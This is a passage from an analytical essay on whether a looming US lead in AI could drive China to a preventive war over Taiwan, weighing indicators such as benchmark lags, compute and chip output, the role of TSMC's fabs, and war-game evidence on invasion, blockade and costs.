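Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing in the same collection, take almost the opposite view of uncertainty. They expect considerable doubt about how large any lead is and how long it will last, and they think this doubt makes dramatic action less attractive. Judging by the table, if Beijing's losses from war are 2 and Washington bargains generously, a 5 per cent doubt is enough to keep the peace, as Vaynman and Volpe would expect. If those losses are small or Beijing expects Washington to take everything, leaders may attack despite serious doubts, and Kreps has good reason to worry.

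In Karl Mueller's view, stability depends less on how fast AGI approaches, or what it would really do, than on what leaders expect of it. Chinese leaders might not be frightened at all. They might be content to follow closely behind the Americans, expecting China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, but he notes that the US government accounts for only a small part of the public discussion. Companies have strong reasons to make big promises, which attract investment. Anthropic calls a large American lead "enormously advantageous" in an essay arguing for tighter export controls. Chinese officials who read the essay could take it as a sales pitch or as a statement of what Americans intend.

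Leaders who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would not be alarmed however visible the shift was. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Two governments looking at the same systems could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and each might enter a war expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side had already compromised its systems.

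Beijing would also have to judge what Washington wanted. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. Limited containment makes feigning friendship less worthwhile for the rival, so the declining state can place more trust in the rival's cooperation. In the model, this keeps the peace even through large shifts in power, and preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows that their aims are incompatible. Beijing does not know how hard a much stronger Washington would press its advantage, but it already knows that its aims for Taiwan conflict with American policy. The result therefore offers only limited reassurance that peace would last.

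### Test scores and the lag in months

Beijing would have to estimate q from indicators that are each weak on their own. One measure of an indicator's strength is how much more likely Beijing would be to see it if a lasting lead were on the way than if it were not. If Beijing starts at 30 per cent and sees an indicator that is twice as likely when a lead is on the way, its estimate should rise to 46 per cent. A second indicator of the same strength would raise it to 63 per cent, above the threshold for a war that costs 1. Beijing would need six such indicators in total to pass the threshold for a war that costs 2.

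Adding up the indicators works only if they are independent, and in AI they often are not. Good test scores attract investment, investment buys chips, and chips produce better test scores. An analyst who counted all three would be counting much of the same evidence three times.

The most familiar indicator is a gap in test scores, such as China's lag of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2026. An index is harder to manipulate than a single test, but companies can still train their models on material that resembles the tests. A follower that trains its model on a stronger model's answers may also do well on familiar questions and badly on new problems, in which case the scores would understate the American lead.

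A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The two estimates partly measure the same thing, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Trump's claim of a year to a year and a half is well above both.

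The lag in August 2026 was about the same as the three-year average. If an American advantage were already compounding, the lag should have been growing. The military gap could still be growing while the lag stays constant, because each month of progress may matter more than the last. The lag also does not measure how many copies of a model each country can run.

These comparisons leave out the wide adoption and robotics that Chinese policy favours, as Kyle Chan pointed out in congressional testimony. A country could fall behind on the index while its factories and armed forces used AI more. Chinese specialists make their own comparisons, such as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. Its introduction treats the countries as two major AI powers that should work together. That does not suggest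 that China expects defeat, although a public report may differ from what officials tell Xi.

### Chips, power and money

Test results describe models that already exist. The bank JPMorganChase argues in a report on the US-Chinese competition that governments should look beyond these results to leading indicators, which change earlier. Compute is the most useful of these indicators, because large data centres take years to build and are visible in satellite images.

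Estimates of the American advantage in compute depend on what analysts count. The tenfold American lead in data centres that Bauschard cites is a count of buildings, regardless of size. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which covered only a fraction of the world's machines, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The International Energy Agency put the American share of data-centre electricity in 2024 at 45 per cent and the Chinese share at 25 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one, but those figures include ordinary work such as storing files and streaming films. For AI alone, Epoch's survey is probably the best guide, although it leaves out secret facilities and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

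China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but this advantage matters little while China is short of chips. If American companies had chips but could not get power for them, their lead would grow more slowly than one would expect from their chip purchases.

China's chip production is a better guide to how long a lead might last. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027, which implies that China's chip shortage will get worse.

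Part of the problem is yield, the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its best AI chips had reached nearly 40 per cent, twice the level of a year before. Doubling it again would take no new machines, but would raise Huawei's output only from the projected 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power to 8 per cent. To catch up, China would also need many more factories, better chip-making machines and more of the fast memory that AI chips use.

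Output can also mislead, because the chips Huawei built from TSMC's parts reflected Huawei's stockpile more than China's capacity to produce chips. American officials who defend export controls also have a reason to present Chinese output as low. But Beijing can ask Huawei and its suppliers for the real figures, so it should know more about output than Washington does. If China's leaders know that yields are rising quickly, they have a private reason to wait.

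China's access to imported chips can change suddenly. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than China could then buy legally, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 policy tightened again, with restrictions on remote access. A shortage that depends on one president's policy is weak evidence of a lasting US lead, because the next decision may end it. Legal sales are also an incomplete measure of China's supply, since they leave out smuggled and rented chips.

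The gap in investment is the widest, at about 23 to one in 2025. This counts only private investment, so it misses much of what the Chinese state and large Chinese companies spend from their own budgets, although Chan lists access to capital among China's constraints. The lag in months has not grown with spending, but the effect may come later, since a company that orders a data centre in 2025 may not train a model in it until 2027.

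### What outsiders cannot see

Every measured lag compares models that companies have released or let others test. If an American company keeps a model to itself for four months, a measured lag of seven months is really 11 months. Chinese companies hold models back too, so the error could go either way. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners made this problem worse, because Chinese developers could not measure the model properly.

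Companies may withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run or because they want to use it for their own research. Beijing would find it hard to tell which reason applied. It would also find it hard to verify a company's claim that AI now does much of its research, since outsiders see the announcement and not the work. In this respect AI comes closest to the hidden build-up that Debs and Monteiro describe, because Beijing may suspect a breakthrough and a company cannot easily prove that it has not made one.

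Weapons in the field are the best evidence of a shift that matters for Taiwan, because the balance in the strait will change only when American forces can do something new there. Such weapons have arrived slowly so far. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, largely to counter China, but it reportedly had only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The following month, China displayed its own large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing.

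Beijing could count drones and still learn little about their software. A new program can make a missile much better at finding ships without changing its appearance. Vaynman and Volpe explain that inspections would not easily solve this, because civilian and military AI are so similar and so widespread that an inspector who saw enough to check on either would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. They suggest that the leading countries and companies could agree to use distinct hardware or technical markers to make military systems easier to recognize. Cyberweapons would remain invisible until someone used them.

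### Which readings would be convincing

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would point to a lasting American lead | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | China about 9 points, or seven months, behind (August 2026) | The gap grows in months as well as points, including on new tests | The gap in months shrinks as progress speeds up |
| Open-weight models | Four to eight months behind closed ones (December 2025) | The lag passes a year and keeps growing | Open models match new closed ones within a few months |
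| Compute | About 75% American and 15% Chinese in a partial survey (2025) | China's share keeps falling, with rented capacity included | China's share rises |
| Power | 45% of data-centre electricity used in the United States, 25% in China (2024) | American power supply keeps pace with chip deliveries | American chips sit idle for lack of power |
| Chinese chip output | Huawei projected at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Output falls behind as projected | A Chinese company trains a leading model on Chinese chips alone |
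| Imported chips | New limits on remote access (November 2026) | Controls last through a change of president and leaks dry up | Large legal sales resume, or smuggling fills the gap |
| Private investment | About 23 times as high in the United States (2025) | The lag grows as new data centres open | The lag stays the same after they open |
| Withheld models | Mythos Preview limited to selected partners (April 2026) | Chinese companies cannot reproduce such a model for a year or more | They reproduce it within months |
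| Military systems | Replicator reportedly well short of its target (August 2025) | American forces near Taiwan field large numbers of much better weapons | China fields equivalents or countermeasures as quickly |

Strong evidence of a lasting lead would have to include three things. China's lag, in months, would have to grow over several generations of models, on tests that nobody could prepare for. Its share of the world's AI compute would have to keep falling even after analysts allowed for smuggled chips and rented compute. Chinese companies would also have to go a year or more without reproducing something an American company had withheld. These indicators cover results, inputs and whether copying still works, so they are less likely than most to share the same error.

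The United States could gain a lead in AI without changing the odds in the Taiwan Strait. To conclude that its chance of taking the island was about to collapse, Beijing would also need signs that American forces could use the lead, such as exercises in which new systems found and sank most of an invasion fleet. The weapons might already be deployed by the time that evidence appeared.

Refuting the idea of a lasting lead would take less evidence. If a Chinese company used Chinese-made chips to match the best withheld American model within a few months, neither export controls nor secrecy could be holding China back for long. A match on imported chips would be weaker evidence, because Washington might still cut off the supply. A match based on stolen weights would show that the lead was insecure, but not that China could produce the next model by itself.

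In late 2026 the indicators conflict. Investment and projected chip output suggest that the US lead will last and perhaps grow. But China's lag has held steady at about seven months, which suggests that the lead is not yet compounding, and autonomous weapons are arriving too slowly to suggest a sudden military shift. An observer who began with a 30 per cent estimate that AI would soon end China's chance of taking Taiwan would have little reason to raise it on this public evidence. Chinese intelligence may know more about withheld models and secret weapons, but it may also be wrong about them, as American intelligence was about Iraq.

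In September 2025 Beijing seemed not to think that the next two or three years of AI would decide the balance of power. That month China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, apparently to push them towards domestic suppliers. A government that expected AI to decide the balance so soon would probably have wanted every chip it could get. However, Chinese officials may have thought that particular chip too weak to matter, or may have changed their minds since then.

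## What a war over Taiwan would do to the US lead in AI

A Chinese government that feared American AI could attack Taiwan with either of two aims. One is denial, or cutting the United States off from Taiwanese chips to slow its AI progress. The other is lock-in, or taking the island while China still can and keeping it after the balance of power has shifted. Lock-in requires China to win, but denial only requires the chip factories to stop, so a long blockade or even a war that ruined them would be enough.

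### From wafer to server

AI chips start in a factory called a fab, where machines etch circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC controls about 90 per cent of production at the precision AI chips need, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, at only 62 per cent. That figure is for factory capacity in 2024 and probably covers a wider range of chips.

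Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips and package each one, joining it to stacks of fast memory on a shared base. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS. The company does 90 per cent of the industry's advanced packaging, according to the news site Domino Theory, and in June 2026 its CoWoS capacity was about 20 per cent short of demand. Packaging limits the production of AI chips more than the supply of wafers does. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity, Epoch AI estimates, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic output.

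Those four designers also used over 90 per cent of the fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, puts the combined market share of two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, at about 88 per cent. The loss of Taiwan would therefore reduce the supply of memory less than the supply of packaging, although a war would also disrupt Korean shipping.

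The last step is to build the chips into servers. Nvidia's newest platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers, but they already do some of that work in Mexico and the United States, and assembly would be much easier to move than a fab.

### American plants in 2026

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's first fab in Arizona is profitable and increasing production. The company planned to start moving equipment into a second fab at the end of 2026 and into a third in September 2027. A fab usually takes at least a year from the start of that move to produce in volume.

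TSMC's first Arizona fab could matter more than its size suggests, because AI uses so few wafers. The four big chip designers needed roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. TSMC originally planned for the fab to make 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. That would have covered about 60 per cent of the 2025 need if the fab had made nothing else, though demand has grown a great deal since.

Packaging is the weak point of US chip production. Nvidia celebrated its first American-made AI chip in October 2025, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Intel packages advanced chips in NewMexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Intel's methods. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in the United States, which could eventually pay for ten fabs and two packaging plants. TechSpot's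 *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that the company has given no construction timetable.

Official targets for moving chip production to the United States exceed what is being built. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip business by 2029, while Taiwan's government has called even a 40 per cent shift of capacity "impossible". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think meaningful independence from Taiwan is unlikely before 2030.

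### How much compute a cut-off would take away

A cut-off would stop new chips from arriving, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. How much computing power the US would lose therefore depends on how fast its stock of chips would otherwise have grown.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, the world's stock would reach the equivalent of roughly 53 million H100s by the end of 2026.

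The table is a rough calculation that assumes a cut-off begins at that point. It sets American compute at 100 and Chinese compute at 20, in line with the five-to-one ratio in Epoch's 2025 survey, and assumes that American compute grows as fast as the world's. Every row assumes that 5 per cent of chips fail each year. Chinese factories start with 4 per cent of world output, the projected ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's.

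| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States at peace, chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year | 251 | 629 | 1,574 |
| United States at peace, chip sales growing 1.5-fold a year | 189 | 320 | 515 |
| United States cut off, no new chips | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| United States cut off, other plants replacing 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of 2026 purchases | 101 | 112 | 137 |
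| China with only its own chips, output doubling every year | 26 | 38 | 62 |
| China with only its own chips, output flat | 22 | 25 | 27 |

With some replacement, the United States would have about as much compute after a year as it had when the war began, compared with roughly twice as much or more in peace. After three years it would have between 9 and 27 per cent of what it would have had in peace. The slower peacetime row may be more realistic for later years, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch doubts that it can keep growing at this pace without an economic transformation.

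American developers could limit the damage by taking compute from other businesses. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, while five American technology companies owned 71 per cent of it, according to Epoch AI. If the developers' share rose from 40 per cent to 71 per cent, they would have nearly 80 per cent more compute, equal to about five months of growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

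Better algorithms would also keep models improving. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, while compute stayed constant, American AI would advance at a little over half its peacetime speed, and a three-year cut-off would delay it by about 16 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. But an intelligence explosion that came mainly from better algorithms could happen using chips the United States already has.

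Estimates of how long the shortage would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and a discussion that predicts about 15 years of chip production at the level of the early 2000s. The length of the shortage depends heavily on whether TSMC's engineers could leave Taiwan, because much of what they know about avoiding defects is not written down where rivals could read it.

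### What China would lose

China would also lose access to chips in a war. Washington would almost certainly stop legal sales of American chips to China and try much harder to stop smuggling and remote rentals of them. Huawei could not replace its stock of TSMC components. Chinese fabs also depend on foreign machines, which their manufacturers might stop repairing.

Chinese industry as a whole would suffer less from the chip shortage than industry elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics models a war in which China stops exporting its own chips. Output of advanced electronics falls by 75 per cent outside China, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30 per cent shortfall in chips. But China's GDP falls by 11 per cent in the first year, compared with 6.6 per cent for the United States, because China trades so much with the countries it would be fighting or alarming. Mickle describes a confidential industry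 report from 2022 that covered only the loss of Taiwan's chips. It also estimated a larger fall in GDP for China (16 per cent) than for the United States (11 per cent).

For the AI race, relative compute matters more than GDP. In the table, the United States has 1.4 to 5 times as much compute as China after three years without Taiwan. After three years of peace it would have at least eight times as much, if export controls held and China had only its own chips. So a cut-off could stop the American lead from widening, but it would not put China ahead within three years. Even a doubling of Chinese output every year looks generous. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

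### Why captured factories would produce little

China would gain far more if it could take over TSMC's fabs and run them. The Baker Institute (2024) expects Beijing to aim to capture much of Taiwan's industrial and technological infrastructure intact. Beijing may well want to, but the fabs would be hard to capture undamaged and harder to operate.

Most of the chip plants are around Hsinchu, next to some of the best beaches for an amphibious landing. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to them may be unavoidable even with precise weapons, because many military targets are close to industrial sites. Cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege.

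A fab that survived the war undamaged would still need supplies from countries that had just sided against China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it also supplies parts and servicing for them. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals. China could provide the gallium and germanium that chipmakers need, but it could not quickly replace ASML's machines. China would also need the cooperation of thousands of engineers, some of whom would have fled.

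If Taiwan surrendered without fighting, its fabs would be intact and perhaps more of their staff would stay. The United States and its allies could still withhold machines and chemicals, and output would then fall as parts wore out. China might gain some know-how for its own fabs, but it would take years to benefit from it.

None of this makes denial harder. A broken fab denies chips to the United States just as well as a captured one.

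### Shield or target

Taiwanese politicians have long called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". The phrase can mean that China will not attack because it needs the chips, or that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls are weakening one deterrent to a Chinese attack, which is China's own reliance on Taiwanese chips. If China cannot buy the best of those chips, it loses less if the fabs stop. If its leaders also come to fear an insurmountable American lead, an attack might seem to offer both unification and a way to level the AI race. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, that it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near, and that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is overblown.

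The argument for striking first makes the doubtful assumption that cutting off Taiwan's chips would level the AI race. The US would keep most of the chips it already has, though its stock would stop growing, and China would still be well behind and short of foreign chips itself. The argument is strongest if Beijing believes that growth in compute over the next few years will decide the race, since stopping that growth would then prevent the outcome it fears most.

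Hsiao takes nearly the opposite view in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations. She argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, and points to a Chinese proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign fabs, including TSMC's. A government that planned to seize those fabs for their output would be unlikely to reduce its industry's reliance on them.

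Her evidence counts against the idea that Beijing would attack to capture TSMC's fabs, but not against the idea that it would attack to deny them to the United States. If Chinese companies stop using TSMC, they have less to lose if its fabs are destroyed, so the proposal could slightly reduce the harm an attack would do to China.

The American half of the shield, the claim that Taiwan's chips would draw the United States into a war, has more explicit defenders. The Stimson Center argues that shared investment in AI could strengthen American interest in Taiwan's security. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) says that a country trying to win the AI race cannot let its chief rival control the industry the race depends on. Both assume that dependence on Taiwan's chips would make Washington more willing to fight. It might instead make a president more cautious,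 because a war to save the fabs could destroy them. Trump's readiness to bargain over arms for Taiwan suggests that dependence does not guarantee that Washington would defend the island. Still, when deciding whether to attack, Beijing has to allow for the possibility that the United States would fight over the chips.

### American plants and export controls

As chip production in Arizona grows, losing access to Taiwan's chips would do the United States less harm. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick infer that Beijing has a reason to attack soon, while doing so would still slow American AI. By this reasoning, expanding production in Arizona would protect the United States in 2032 but raise the risk of an attack before then.

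Domestic plants could remove most of the motive for a preventive strike by replacing only part of Taiwan's output. The computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling about every nine months. If American plants supplied half the country's chips and could keep expanding at that rate, losing the other half would set deliveries back by only about nine months, and few leaders would start a major war over a delay that short. The United States is still far from this position, and its packaging plants would have to grow along with its fabs.

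Chip plants in the United States give Beijing a reason to attack sooner if it mainly wants to slow American AI. But if it mainly wants Taiwan, it might do better to wait until the United States has its own chips and less reason to defend the island. According to the Stimson Center, this worries many Taiwanese, whose trust in the United States has fallen as Washington has pressed TSMC to move production.

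In the worked example, export controls strengthen Beijing's motive to attack in two ways. They make the feared American lead larger and longer, which raises Δ, the fall in Beijing's chance of winning. They also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped, which lowers c_B, its cost of war. Chinese companies do face a shortage of compute. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business said that nobody would deny China was "facing limited computing power", and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked compute.

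Looser US export controls on chips would give China more to lose from a war, but also more chips to use in fighting it. They might reassure Beijing most if it believed they would last, but it has little reason to believe that after several reversals of American policy. China has so far responded to the controls by building up its own chip industry and restricting exports of rare earths, which its leaders evidently prefer to war.

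### Whether a conquered Taiwan would stay conquered

The case for seizing Taiwan now to lock in control of it has a different weakness. If American AI will soon be powerful enough to make the island impossible for China to take, it might also be powerful enough to help the United States take it back.

In the extreme case of the worked example, Beijing is about to lose all chance of winning. Peace is then worth at most 1 to it, while war gives it an even chance of holding the island. If the United States would eventually reverse a Chinese victory, war is worthwhile only if China first keeps Taiwan for at least about five years with war costs of 1, nearly nine years with costs of 2, or about fifteen years with costs of 3.

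China might hold on that long against a moderate American lead. After a conquest, the United States would be the one sending an invasion fleet across open water, and AI that helped defenders would now help China. Taiwan's own government and army would be gone. As long as China could still destroy American cities, a president would have to accept a serious risk of nuclear war to recover the island.

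The island would be worth much less to China if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States could disarm China, it could order Chinese forces to leave Taiwan without having to land there. Ports on Taiwan's east coast would give Chinese submarines quicker access to deep water and might help some of them hide, but they would not protect the missile launchers on the mainland or China's computer networks. Taking Taiwan therefore makes more sense as a response to American forces that are merely better in the strait than as protection from the superintelligence that the most alarmed writers have in mind.

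### How the United States would respond

A war could also speed up the American military growth that China wanted to prevent. In peacetime that growth faces serious political obstacles. Brookings (2026) describes how hard it would be to pay for a much larger defence budget through higher taxes, cuts to social programmes or more debt, and notes that promises to shift money towards Asia have not been kept for over a decade. An attack that killed American troops would probably remove many of these obstacles, as Japan's attack did in 1941.

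It would probably do the same for AI. Leaders might start secret crash programmes, as the essay on Taiwan war timelines suggests. Washington could also move compute from advertising and entertainment to weapons design, or pay whatever it cost to build packaging plants that no company would build for profit.

Shortages would slow this effort at first. American weapons also need chips, and many need magnets and minerals that come mostly from China. China has larger factories and might replace its losses faster than the United States for a year or two. If China won a short war, it would hold Taiwan during that period, while the United States was still behind in rearming.

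That rearmament would let Washington try to reverse the result sooner, and China would need to hold Taiwan for at least five years. The war would also change what Washington wanted. Before the war, Beijing could hope that a much stronger United States would leave China alone, because Americans had little reason not to, but it could hardly count on that after a war that had killed thousands of Americans and wrecked the world's chip supply.

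## Beijing's chance of winning and the cost of trying

The worked example gave Beijing an even chance of taking Taiwan and varied the cost of war from 1 to 3, on a scale where permanent control of the island is worth 10. War games and economic models offer some evidence for better estimates, but their designers were studying how a war might go, and Chinese leaders may expect something different.

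### Games of an invasion

The most detailed public war games come from CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Fixed rules, based on past landings such as Normandy and on published weapons data, determined the outcome of each battle. A run usually covered the first three or four weeks of fighting. The staff then judged who was winning, mainly by whether China held ports and airports it could use to bring in more troops.

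In the base scenario Taiwan resists, American forces join within days, and Japan lets them fly from bases on its territory. China lost at least 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet in all three runs. On average it ended with 30,000 troops on the island, supplied only from the air and holding 7 per cent of the territory. Two runs ended in clear Chinese defeats and the third in a stalemate that was going against China.

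Most of the other runs used assumptions that favoured China. The most important was that the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile designed for targets on land, could not hit ships. The United States would have thousands of these missiles, and the base scenario assumed that they could hit ships at least sometimes. Most runs without that ability, which often included other setbacks such as a late American entry, ended in stalemate, and China did not clearly win any of them. China won when Taiwan fought alone.

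These results do not give a percentage for p, because the designers chose assumptions to find out which ones mattered. A game in which America arrives late may be far more or less likely than one in which it arrives on time. The results also differ from those of the US military's secret games, which China often wins, according to analysts cited by The Washington Times (2023).

### Whether China could win now

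In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Digi24's *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă China ar ataca Taiwanul* recounts his reasoning at length. If Beijing had cared only about Taiwan, it would have bought thousands of landing craft and hundreds of ships to carry tanks across the strait. Instead, it spread its money across aircraft carriers, space systems, nuclear weapons and coastal defence. Army officers still dominate the armed forces, and Blair found that many of the generals he met did not know the basics of naval warfare. He also thinks that military technology now favours Taiwan and the United States.

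Thomas Shugart (2026), a former US submarine officer, replies in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* that Blair counts only the Chinese navy's own landing ships. China has practised launching armoured vehicles from modified civilian ferries and has built floating bridges to unload ships where there is no port. Shugart adds that China is making more than 800 offensive missiles a year. He is also sceptical about drones. Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 over five years, as many as Ukraine would make in roughly ten days at its planned 2026 rate.

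Shugart notes that over about a decade China built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters, while the US Air Force built 22 in the region. In the CSIS base scenario, about 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground, so the gap in shelters affects one of the main causes of American losses. But China still lost the runs of that scenario, because its ships sank faster than its army could build up ashore.

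Shugart says that China may have a credible path to success, but that success against American intervention is far from assured. Blair's evidence better supports the claim that China's odds are low than the claim that it cannot win. If the United States fights, a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a Chinese victory seems compatible with both men's evidence, though neither gives a number.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

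Xi has removed much of his high command. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who headed the joint staff. That left Xi and one other member on a commission that had started with seven in 2022. An invasion needs close coordination between services, so the loss of senior commanders probably lowers China's odds of winning for some years and gives it a reason to wait. The removals may also have made the remaining officers less willing to tell Xi that an invasion would fail.

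China's exercises have grown. During a named exercise in December 2025, Taiwan counted 130 Chinese aircraft and 14 naval vessels in one day, according to Fair Observer. In early November 2026, China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. A Taiwanese official quoted in The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* said the vessels came from three regional commands and their scale suggested rehearsal for a blockade and wider operations. On 13 November, about 70 vessels were still within the first island chain, the line of islands that includes Japan and Taiwan. The day before, Xi had urged peaceful unification in a major speech that did not mention force.

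The November deployment is weak evidence of a coming attack. China also had more than 100 ships at sea in early December 2025, and The Telegraph India's *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia* quotes a source who called that deployment routine. El Español's *China despliega más de cien buques en el Pacífico* (2026) reports that Chinese flights near Taiwan reached a 2026 record of 49 aircraft in a day. But flights had been fewer in 2026 than in earlier years, according to ABC Color's *China mantiene desplegados más de cien buques en el Pacífico occidental* (2026). Frequent exercises still give crews practice and make it harder for Taiwan to recognize the start of a real attack.

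Doubts about the United States may have changed Beijing's odds more than any military exercise. Jennifer Kavanagh, writing for Brookings, notes that Washington admits in its 2025 National Security Strategy that the balance of forces could become so unfavourable "as to make defending that island impossible". Some observers thought that Trump's ambivalence about Taiwan, and the transfer of American defences to the Middle East for the war with Iran, might tempt Beijing to attack before the end of 2026. Foreign Affairs' *Why China Waits* (2026) disputes this. Still, the Iran war used up a great many American munitions, according to CNAS (2026). In every run of the CSIS base scenario, the United States fired its whole stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles in the first week. An attack timed to exploit low American stocks would be opportunistic rather than preventive.

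### Blockade instead of invasion

China could also try to cut off Taiwan's fuel. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028. If no supplies got through, natural gas ran out after about 10 days, coal after 7 weeks and oil after 20 weeks. Food was not a problem.

As with an invasion, the result depended mainly on the United States. Without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40 per cent of the ships bound for Taiwan, and Washington had to enter the war or accept Taiwan's surrender. With American help, convoys usually kept the island supplied. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes one run in which electricity fell to 35 per cent of normal and then recovered fully, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

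A blockade can begin with coast guard boardings and few deaths, and Beijing can call it off more easily than an invasion. But two of five war games in which the players could choose how far to escalate ended in general war, with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. A blockade was also poor preparation for an invasion, because it alerted other countries and China sometimes lost ships it would need for the landing.

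For a China that feared future American power, another weakness of a blockade is that its gains would be easier to reverse than those of an occupation. A successful blockade would probably produce concessions from a Taiwanese government that still existed, and a stronger United States could later encourage that government to withdraw them.

### What a war would cost

The Bloomberg Economics losses given earlier, 11 per cent of GDP for China and 6.6 per cent for the United States, cover only the first year of a war. An earlier version of the model, from January 2024, put the world's loss at about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of output, from the combined effects of lost chips, disrupted shipping, trade barriers and a financial shock. In the same study, a year-long blockade cost the world about half as much. In 2022, Rhodium Group instead added up the economic activity that a blockade would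 put at risk, which came to more than $2 trillion before any sanctions or fighting. That total measures exposure, so it cannot be compared directly with a fall in GDP.

Sanctions could make China's losses much larger. Eyck Freymann proposes that the United States and its allies prepare a near-total economic break with China, so that a war would be, in Mint's summary, "suicidal for the Chinese economy". Allies might not go through with it, since they would suffer too.

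In the base scenario of the CSIS wargames, China lost an average of 138 ships and roughly 160 aircraft. It also suffered about 22,000 casualties, and most of its 30,000 surviving troops on Taiwan would probably have become prisoners. The United States lost an average of 270 aircraft and 17 ships, including two carriers in every run. Cancian and colleagues expect American casualties in three weeks to reach about half the total from 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

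The risk of nuclear war is harder to estimate. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports 15 war games of an invasion set in 2028, in which the players could recommend using nuclear weapons. China's invasion force faced defeat in 12 games, and in seven of those the Chinese team chose to use nuclear weapons to rescue it. Three games ended in attacks on cities that killed hundreds of millions of people. China never won completely, but in five games it ended up holding part of the island.

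Cancian warns against treating these counts as probabilities. The players acted as military commanders, and the games largely left out the politicians who would make the decision. Results from other exercises differ on how strong the pressure to use nuclear weapons would be. The pressure was low in the two games that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* covers. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* found strong pressure, but concluded that the two sides could stop short of a large nuclear exchange.

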